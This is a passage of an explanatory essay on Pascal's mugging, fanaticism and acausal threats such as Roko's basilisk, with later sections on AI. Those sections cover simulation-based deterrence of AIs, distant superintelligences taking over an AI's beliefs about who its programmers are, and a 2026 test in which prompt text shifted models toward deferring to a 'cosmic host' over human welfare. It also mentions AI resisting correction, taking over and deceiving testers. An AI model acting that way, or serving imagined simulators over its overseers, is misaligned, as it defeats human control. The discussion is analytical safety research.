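Robin Hanson, who also led the work on grabby civilizations, suggested a reason why the probability should shrink as the stakes grow. If the fate of a million people depends on one person's choice, only a few of those people can be in the position of choosing. A randomly selected person's chance of having such power over N people is therefore roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*. Multiplying that chance by the number of people at stake gives about 1, whether N is a thousand or 3↑↑↑3.

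The penalty can go too far. In Yudkowsky's example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). When you refuse, he opens a fiery portal in the sky. You still don't believe him, because no evidence that human senses could take in would overcome odds of a googolplex to one against him. Later, a colleague shows you simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. You reject those too, because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give us too much influence over the future.

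Yudkowsky's partial answer is that evidence can still affect what you do. Suppose the portal is a billion times more likely to appear if the mugger is honest. Seeing it then raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. Paying him now saves a billion lives on average, so you pay, even though you are almost certain he is lying. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious" and called the problem wide open, but he had no better alternative.

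One commenter pointed out that the penalty doesn't apply to bystanders who overhear the mugger, because they have no power over the googolplex. They might therefore find his story far more believable than you do. It is odd that people with the same evidence should disagree so much just because he spoke to one of them.

The penalty applies poorly when the person threatened is the only victim. Hanson's reasoning is based on the number of people affected, and having power over your own future is not unusual. A threat to punish one builder for a trillion years therefore gets no penalty for its length, while a threat to harm a trillion strangers is penalized for its number of victims.

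Yudkowsky mentions a version that counts events instead of people, which might fill this gap. Suppose a builder lives for 50 years and then faces 50 billion years of punishment. Only about one in a billion moments of the builder's existence would come before the punishment. Someone living through an ordinary moment could take this as evidence against such a future, and the longer the punishment, the stronger the evidence. But the same reasoning would make any very long life seem improbable, including a happy one, and it depends on how to reason as one observer among many, which is disputed.

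Physics may also limit the stakes. Yudkowsky thinks that the original problem needs numbers like a googolplex, and that our universe, with about 10⁸⁰ atoms within range of our telescopes, is too small to cause it. He thought even Bostrom's 10¹⁸ happy days were too few, because he would give a stranger's claim to magic powers a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. A superintelligence in our universe has limited matter and energy, so the punishment it could inflict has a limit, though a very high one. We know nothing about the resources of a being that simulates us from outside.

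### The case for fanaticism

Each of these solutions has a drawback that some philosophers think is too serious to accept. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of enormous value to a guarantee of a modest amount. Harris, in *Summary*, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. The first provides mosquito nets, and a donation of £1,500 will very probably save a life. The second hopes to simulate brains so that valuable lives can continue far into the future, but its own staff would admit that this is probably physically impossible. If the possible benefit is large enough, a fanatic chooses the second charity.

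Beckstead and Thomas imagine you on your deathbed, where God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years but works only 99.9% of the time, and you accept. He then offers 100 years, with a chance only 0.1% lower, and keeps offering trades on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

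Every trade multiplied the prize by ten for a very small extra risk, so refusing any one of them looks too timid, but taking all of them looks reckless. The only other option is to say that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must accept one of these three results.

The same problem arises with suffering. Someone who is reckless about harm will accept a definite loss to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough. A builder who gives up a career out of fear of a distant superintelligence may be doing this.

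Wilkinson lists other problems with rejecting fanaticism. If you reject it, you must turn down some trades that look attractive, and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or choose between them based on absurdly small differences in probability. Your choices may also depend on events you can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. In many cases you must decline to rank two options even though you know how you would rank them if you learned more. He thinks fanaticism is more plausible than these consequences.

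Fanaticism has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg game, you have a ½ chance of winning 2 units, a ¼ chance of winning 4, a ⅛ chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize you could win is finite, so the game is better than any of its possible results, and you would want to exchange whatever you won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory either leads to a game like this or violates an even more basic principle about comparing gambles.

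Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* rejects fanaticism. Defenders of fanaticism warn that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, but Barrett replies that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger with reflection. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2025) argues that completely avoiding fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, within limits that exclude the most thorough forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

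This debate makes it harder to dismiss a distant threat just because it is improbable, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey the threat. Fanaticism implies that a tiny chance of a large enough harm would outweigh a certain loss, but a fanatic still needs to know which choice makes that harm more likely. A consistent fanatic would also have to consider every other remote possibility with enormous stakes, including those nobody finds frightening.

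### Falling back on common sense

People have to decide what to do before philosophers agree about any of this. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, Schwitzgebel (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory breaks when values are huge. He says we can then set it aside, since humans have managed without it for almost all of their history. Yudkowsky reacted similarly to the mugger in 2007: "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars."

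There are good grounds for this when an argument is strange, frightening and hard to check, even though it can look like giving up on reason. A strange argument takes us outside the situations in which we have learned to recognize mistakes. Fear makes a conclusion feel more urgent without making it more probable. If nobody can test the argument, we may never find an error in it. Beckstead and Thomas add that when the stakes seem enormous and tiny probabilities matter, we naturally wonder whether we are being tricked or have misjudged the evidence. The chance that the reasoning contains a mistake may be far greater than the probability it produces.

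Acting on such arguments would also be a bad policy, because anyone could change your plans by inventing a larger punishment. You would spend your life responding to whichever story was most extreme.

On LessWrong, a user who feared Roko's basilisk objected that common sense is just the intuition most people share, and that it has often been wrong, especially about things humans didn't evolve to deal with, such as a superintelligence. The user also thought the comparison with a mugger was unfair, because we have reasons to expect a superintelligence, whereas nobody expects a mugger to be a wizard.

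The first objection is correct but limited. In the 1840s, many doctors thought it absurd that their own unwashed hands were killing patients, but hospitals could test the idea, and deaths fell when doctors washed their hands. Likewise, astronomers can look for asteroids. Common sense should give way to evidence of this kind, but there is none for the threat from a distant superintelligence. The second objection addresses only the first step of the argument, that a superintelligence exists. The doubtful step is that it would punish particular people over a demand they had to guess.

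Yudkowsky has a useful reply to people who worry that they may be wrong to give such a threat almost no weight. In his thought experiment, a mugger asks him to imagine the sky opening, and argues that since seeing this would change his mind, he should take the threat seriously now. Yudkowsky answers that he would reconsider if he saw it, but that imagining it gives him no evidence for the threat.

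### When the worry won't go away

Some people find these ideas very distressing. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Raymond Arnold wrote that a new user arrived "once a month or so" with fears about Roko's basilisk or something similar. Others would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would ask about some special case the explanation hadn't covered.

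Arnold came to think that more explanation rarely helped. Many of these people seemed caught in a loop in which worrying led to more worrying. Some might have been anxious for an unrelated reason and attached the feeling to this idea. He acknowledges it is hard to tell whether you yourself are investigating a real problem or stuck in such a loop, but thinks the loop is more likely if you are distressed.

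A frightened person may feel obliged to keep studying until they are certain they are safe. Arnold, who doesn't think these threats work on humans, answers that if there were an exception, further study would be more likely to make things worse than better. Either way, it is reasonable to stop without having answered every objection.

His practical advice is mostly ordinary, such as finding something else interesting to think about, getting enough sleep, eating well, seeing friends and exercising. He suggests starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is difficult. He expects therapy to help, and mentions self-help books based on cognitive behavioural therapy for people who find therapy too hard to arrange. If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, he recommends asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. He guesses that more than 30% of people whose worry has lasted over a month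 need treatment for one of these.

Talking to a friend may help too, preferably in person or by video. Friends sometimes dismiss the subject, so Arnold suggests asking them to take it seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. The limit reassures the friend that the discussion will end, and a gap between conversations gives the worried person time to think.

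Arnold calls all of these first guesses. He hadn't watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, and he asked readers who had recovered to describe what had worked. But he knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously as a subject and weren't afraid of it. Some worked on AI alignment, and others had ordinary jobs, made music or went hiking.

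## Which arguments about AI does the symmetry weaken?

Opposing threats can weaken an argument about AI only if the argument depends on how some unseen mind would respond to our choices. Suppose Ana joins an AI company because she fears Roko's basilisk. Ben resigns from it because he fears a distant superintelligence, and Carla resigns because the company's newest model keeps deceiving its testers. The symmetry gives Ana and Ben a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't weaken Carla's reason, which depends only on how the company's own model behaves.

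### Threats for and against building

Ana can no longer use her argument to decide what to do. Something might punish her for helping to build an AI, just as something might punish her for not helping, so she needs a reason to think one danger is greater. The reasons offered so far, such as the basilisk's fame, are weak. Replacing the punishment with a reward doesn't help her, because an AI might give a wonderful afterlife to everyone who helped to create it, but a distant superintelligence might give one to everyone who didn't help.

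Ben's argument has the same fault. He can't use his distant superintelligence to dismiss Ana's fear and then ignore the basilisk when he defends his own fear. He also has to consider Bostrom's cosmic host, which might dislike a pause that was likely to become permanent. The case for a pause therefore needs better support than Ben's argument, even though the argument may appeal to people who already want governments to pause AI development.

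The symmetry does not weaken Roko's own recommendation to avoid a design that might torture people. The recommendation depends on a prediction about what a machine would do, and it is good advice if that prediction is right.

### The ordinary case for concern

Carla's reason is part of a much more common argument. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want, so the AI may learn a goal that nobody intended. Whatever the goal is, a capable enough AI will have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from correcting it, and it could then cause a catastrophe.

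People can check parts of this argument. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the text about AI in a language model's initial training data affects how well the model behaves afterwards, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it. Researchers can test this by changing the text and training another model, but they can't run such experiments on a distant superintelligence.

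The ordinary case for worrying about AI doesn't involve a threat. A misaligned AI would harm people because they were in its way, not to influence choices they had made years earlier, so refusing to give in wouldn't protect them. Inventing an opposite danger wouldn't answer the concern either, just as imagining a spirit that destroys repaired bridges wouldn't answer an engineer's warning about a cracked one.

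AI might also bring benefits, such as cures for diseases, but we can weigh these against the dangers by looking at evidence. Other doubts remain, such as DiGiovanni's worry that we can't tell whether AI safety research helps on balance, which would apply even if nobody had ever thought of a threat.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

Some critics say that concern about AI is itself a Pascal's mugging, because it lets the size of a disaster outweigh any doubt that the disaster will happen.

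This would be a good objection if the case for concern relied on a tiny probability, but the people who worry most think the probability is high. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi complains that Yudkowsky and Soares tell people there is a greater than 90% chance that AI will kill their children. He prefers the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions. These estimates may be far too high, but that would be an ordinary mistake, to be corrected by examining the evidence. Even a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so the argument doesn't need astronomical stakes.

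A subtler version of the charge is that any one person's chance of making a difference is tiny, like a mugger's chance of telling the truth. Suppose 10,000 researchers could together reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Each would reduce it by only one in a million on average, but these contributions add up to a full percentage point, as individual votes add up to an election result. By contrast, if each of 10,000 muggers has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of telling the truth, as the mugger does in Bostrom's story, paying them all gives only about a one in a trillion chance that any of them will deliver.

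The charge of fanaticism does apply to some arguments about AI, such as the argument that a project with almost no chance of working deserves support because 10⁵⁰ future people might benefit. The ordinary case doesn't depend on that argument.

### Deterring an AI with simulations

The ordinary case for caution about AI would be weaker if unseen powers were likely to restrain a dangerous AI. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence, that people might create such a restraint themselves.

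He imagined an AI whose only goal is to finish a long calculation, and which is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. Years earlier, somebody publicly promised that if humanity built a friendly AI instead, they would ask it to simulate the dangerous one, with the observations it would have had in reality. If the simulated AI tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it decided not to, they would let it finish. The real dangerous AI has read about this promise on the internet and can't tell whether it is real or simulated, so it may decide not to destroy humanity.

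Nelson worked out an example on the blog that published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who will build an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, but Bob would accidentally build one that takes over the world and cares only about its own reward. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate Bob's and cut off the simulated AI's reward unless it leaves people free.

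Suppose Bob's AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world ruthlessly, 0.999 if it leaves people free, and 0 if it is ruthless in the simulation and Alice's AI cuts it off. If p is the chance that it is in the simulation, ruthlessness earns 1 − p on average, while leaving people free earns 0.999 either way. Bob's AI should therefore leave people free whenever p is above 0.001. The threshold is this low because leaving people free reduces its reward so little.

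Nelson listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real. It might aim never to let rewards or punishments manipulate it, or it might create many copies of itself. A LessWrong user added that the AI could rewrite itself to ignore such threats before it looked at the outside world. An accurate simulation would then contain an AI that nobody could deter. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but likely enough to be worth trying.

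He also admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this reasoning about themselves. People hear that they might be living in a simulation and carry on as before. He asked whether an AI might take the possibility more seriously.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of control "anthropic capture". Alexey Turchin developed Nelson's idea in *Message to Any Future AI*. Turchin argues that an AI reading the message is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and that there may be further simulations outside that one. An AI that escaped from one simulation would therefore still have a reason to behave.

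### A Hail Mary pass

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes plans to fall back on if we can't give an AI human values in time. He calls them Hail Marys, after the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. The hope is that AIs elsewhere have better values than ours will, and that we can make ours follow their lead.

In one version, our AI would work out what alien superintelligences would tell it to do if they could hear its question, and then do it. In another, we would give our AI a goal that only others can fulfill. It might want every distant superintelligence to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Making one would take an alien almost no effort, and in return our AI would do something the alien wanted here. If some aliens cared about young civilizations, they could ask it to look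 after us.

Bostrom combines the two goals in a formula:

U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂)

U₁ is how well the AI achieves its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie, and γ is the weight of the cookies. Suppose the AI wants to turn galaxies into paperclips and can reach 10¹¹ of them. With γ at 0.1, persuading another 1% of the aliens to make cookies raises U by 0.1%, so the AI should be willing to give up about 10⁸ galaxies for it. (Bostrom gives 10⁹, but the formula gives 10⁸.) If aliens capture only 1% of this gain, only 1% of them care about humans at all, and that concern has only 1% of the influence over what they do, humans would still get about 100 galaxies.

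This calculation assumes that the remaining aliens are indifferent to us on balance. If just as many wanted our AI to harm humans, and would give up as much for it, the two groups would cancel out. Bostrom suggests filters to reduce this risk. For example, if we thought AIs modelled on brains were usually kinder than AIs produced by artificial evolution, our AI could want cookies only from those modelled on brains.

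The plan to get help from distant superintelligences could also give them a new motive to oppose their rivals. If every superintelligence that makes a cookie gets an equal share of influence over our AI, an alien could gain influence by copying itself. Bostrom's remedy is to count only superintelligences that arose independently. But he points out that an alien would then have a reason to prevent other AIs from arising, because each one would dilute its share. Distance would usually stop it from acting on that motive.

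### Could simulators persuade an AI to spare us?

In Matolcsi's version of Nelson's plan, our descendants would reward simulated AIs that spared their creators. An AI that left the humans alone and changed its code so that it could never harm them would get ten real planets. An AI that didn't could expect at most a server to run on. The AI would have to make this change before it became clever enough to test whether its world was real.

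Suppose an AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a chance p that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it gains 10p planets on average and loses 1 − p planets on average, because it gives up the Earth if its world is real. It should therefore spare us if p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

An AI that has to protect people may lose more than one planet, because it may take longer to build its first spacecraft, and each year's delay puts a few more galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, even if aliens were expanding towards it. He thinks our descendants could give the AI more than that in return.

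Soares had already argued that decision theory won't save us and raised several objections to proposals like this one. One is that humanity may succeed in hardly any worlds. If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses from here, only about one branch of reality in 4 × 10²² would contain survivors. They might not be able to get back a single star, even by trading everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could come from any civilization roughly like ours, including one that took a better path 200 years ago, so our chances from today aren't what matters.

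Soares also thinks the survivors would struggle to work out what the AI wanted, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This is a problem for a trade between strangers, but a simulator can watch the AI and reward it with whatever it values. Finally, Soares suspects that our descendants would rather use their resources for something else. Matolcsi answers that plenty of people, himself included, would give up a few planets to save a world like their own.

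Even if Matolcsi is right, his argument only makes it less likely that an AI takeover would kill everyone. He accepts that an AI might kill a great many people while taking control, and that humanity would lose almost everything beyond the Earth. He still thinks building an AI that escapes human control would be a terrible idea.

### Do opposing simulators cancel out?

Soares's most important objection is a version of the many-gods objection. He sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans, even if it is in a simulation. They might reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews.

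Matolcsi replies that the AI should ask who would want to simulate this particular moment on Earth. The descendants of humans are an obvious answer, and they have a clear reason to care what happens to humans. He admits that the AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it couldn't tell whom to please, but he finds this unlikely.

*Our Reality*, however, proposes that our world is a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. Such a simulator would want the people inside to believe what people in an unsimulated world believe, so it would avoid revealing itself. If it wanted to learn what real AIs do, it would have no obvious reason to reward mercy.

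Only simulators who would reward the AI for refusing to spare us can cancel the offer from those who would reward it for sparing us. Simulators who don't care about humans have no effect, just as a god who saves everyone doesn't affect Pascal's wager. Suppose there is a 20% chance that simulators will give the AI ten planets for sparing us, a 5% chance that they will give it ten planets for refusing, and a 75% chance that its world is real, in which case refusing gains it one planet, ours. Sparing us is then worth 2 planets on average and refusing is worth 1.25, so the AI should spare us. If the chances are instead 12%, 8% and 80%, sparing us is worth 1.2 planets and refusing is worth 1.6. Refusing can therefore be the better choice even when simulators are less likely to reward it than to reward sparing us.

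The AI is still in a better position than someone choosing between the basilisk and a distant superintelligence. That person can't both build an AI and refuse to build it, but the AI could spare the Earth and also make some corkscrews. Mercy is compatible with most of the other things simulators might want. The simulators' likely ancestry also gives the AI a plausible way to break the tie. Matolcsi thinks humans are probably in a simulation too, but tentatively concludes that this shouldn't change how we live, because we have no comparable guess about what our simulators want from us.

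An AI may also be easier to influence than a person. Anyone with its code could run exact copies of it and give them the same inputs. It might understand other minds well enough to tell a real offer from a bluff, which humans probably can't do. It might also act on a strange calculation that a person would ignore.

Matolcsi hopes that an AI will read his post and take it as evidence that civilizations like ours run such simulations. The findings of *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that his post could also shape an AI's habits directly during training, even if his argument doesn't convince it. Stories about AIs that betray their makers could do the same.

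If friendly simulators could influence an AI, hostile ones might be able to as well. This makes it risky to rely on the AI's willingness to reason about unseen minds.

### Changing what an AI believes about its surroundings

Yudkowsky warns about this danger in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Suppose we build an AI that tries to do what its programmers want, and that identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence simulates a million copies of the AI and supplies their keystrokes. Our AI can't tell whether it is one of the copies. It may conclude that the odds are a million to one in favor of the distant superintelligence being its programmer, and start doing what that superintelligence wants.

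According to Arbital, this could happen if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its observations.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to follow logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings.

The harm comes from our AI's own model of the distant superintelligence, so no signal has to reach the Earth, and an AI that never thought about such beings would be safe. The distant superintelligence would prefer our AI to imagine the copies without anyone running them. But if our AI could tell whether the copies were being run, running them might still be worthwhile, because a young AI would take few resources to simulate and might control a large region of space.

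Yudkowsky recommends preventing most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences. He also suggests alarms that go off if an AI starts doing so, and checks that depend on something we directly control, such as a switch whose signal the AI receives regardless of what it believes about the rest of the world.

A commenter doubted that anyone could stop a sophisticated AI from considering an idea that humans had already thought of, but was more hopeful that AIs would learn from experience. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes on that basis, but it ought to notice a pattern after the first hundred. The reply was that learning from experience helps only if the belief is false. If a distant superintelligence really is running a million copies of the AI, the AI is right about the odds, and we need a safeguard that works even then.

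Christiano, whom Arbital credits with noticing the security problem, has made a related argument about the universal prior. This is the rule from the discussion of Pascal's mugging that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. A predictor that uses the rule considers every program that could have produced its data. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that predictors elsewhere use this rule. They could then produce data that matches what a predictor has seen so far, but changes when somebody is about to make an important decision.

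The predictor would rely on their data if describing their universe and the place where they write the data took fewer digits than describing our universe and the location of the predictor's camera. This might happen because the beings can choose a place that is easy to describe, while the camera could be anywhere. No real computer can apply the universal prior exactly, since that involves running every possible program, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to practical AIs. Christiano himself thought researchers should concentrate on more pressing and less strange problems first.

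This danger remains even if superintelligences oppose each other. If one runs 60 million copies of our AI and another runs 40 million, our AI may serve the first. Its programmers don't regain control whichever one it serves. A person who imagines two opposite threats can go back to ordinary reasons for acting, but an AI may not be able to if its goals depend on who is probably simulating it.

This possibility also weakens Ben's argument. A superintelligence that could take control of young AIs in this way would have a reason to welcome them, because it would gain a servant in a region it could never reach. If it scared the builders off, it would have no servant there.

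### How language models respond to a cosmic host

Current language models can't model a distant superintelligence in any detail, but researchers can test whether these models will defer to one. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) describes an attempt to test this, based on Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents should cooperate with distant agents who make decisions in a similar way.

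The experimenter began with a 37-clause set of principles modelled on one that the AI company Anthropic had published. Six delegates proposed amendments to each clause. Five represented schools of ethics, such as Kantian ethics, and the sixth represented the norms of a cosmic host, according to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. This produced one "constitution" that gave the host a 10% chance of existing and another that gave it 90%.

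Language models also wrote 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, the model taking the test had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. It did this both with and without a constitution in its prompt, usually three times each way.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time, more often than the Claude and GPT models. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points under the 90% constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the host.

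Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all follow. It had more effect than the 90% constitution on several models:

| Model | Change with the 90% constitution | Change with the abstract constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
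| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

This suggests that the Gemini models were responding to the reasoning about decisions and not just to talk of aliens. Questions based on Newcomb's problem support this, since the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. But OLMo's answers moved the other way, so its results in the table may not reflect any such reasoning. The abstract constitution also lacked the 90% version's rule that put preventing severe suffering first, and this omission could explain part of its effect.

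The rule made a clear difference in a scenario called the Empathy Engine, which involved trillions of simulated beings who were suffering. Several models chose the host without a constitution but switched to reducing suffering under the 90% version. One version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 argued that agents who accepted such suffering would destroy the basis for cooperating across possible worlds.

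The models also discussed Bostrom's paper with one another. The experimenter told one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be sympathetic to the host and another to criticize it, and the sympathetic copy had given up by about the 24th turn. Gemini raised the possibility of blackmail through simulated suffering and coined the phrase "False God Exploit" for the vulnerability to attackers that deference to a cosmic host would create.

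These are small tests of models from early 2026, using scenarios that other models wrote. The experimenter acknowledges that the models may have been matching patterns in the text instead of reasoning about it. The tests also measured how willing the models were to follow a host's preferences, not how easily threats would sway them. Still, a few pages of text changed how often some models put a supposed cosmic authority ahead of human welfare. Anyone who can write a prompt can supply such text, which suggests a danger even if no cosmic host exists.
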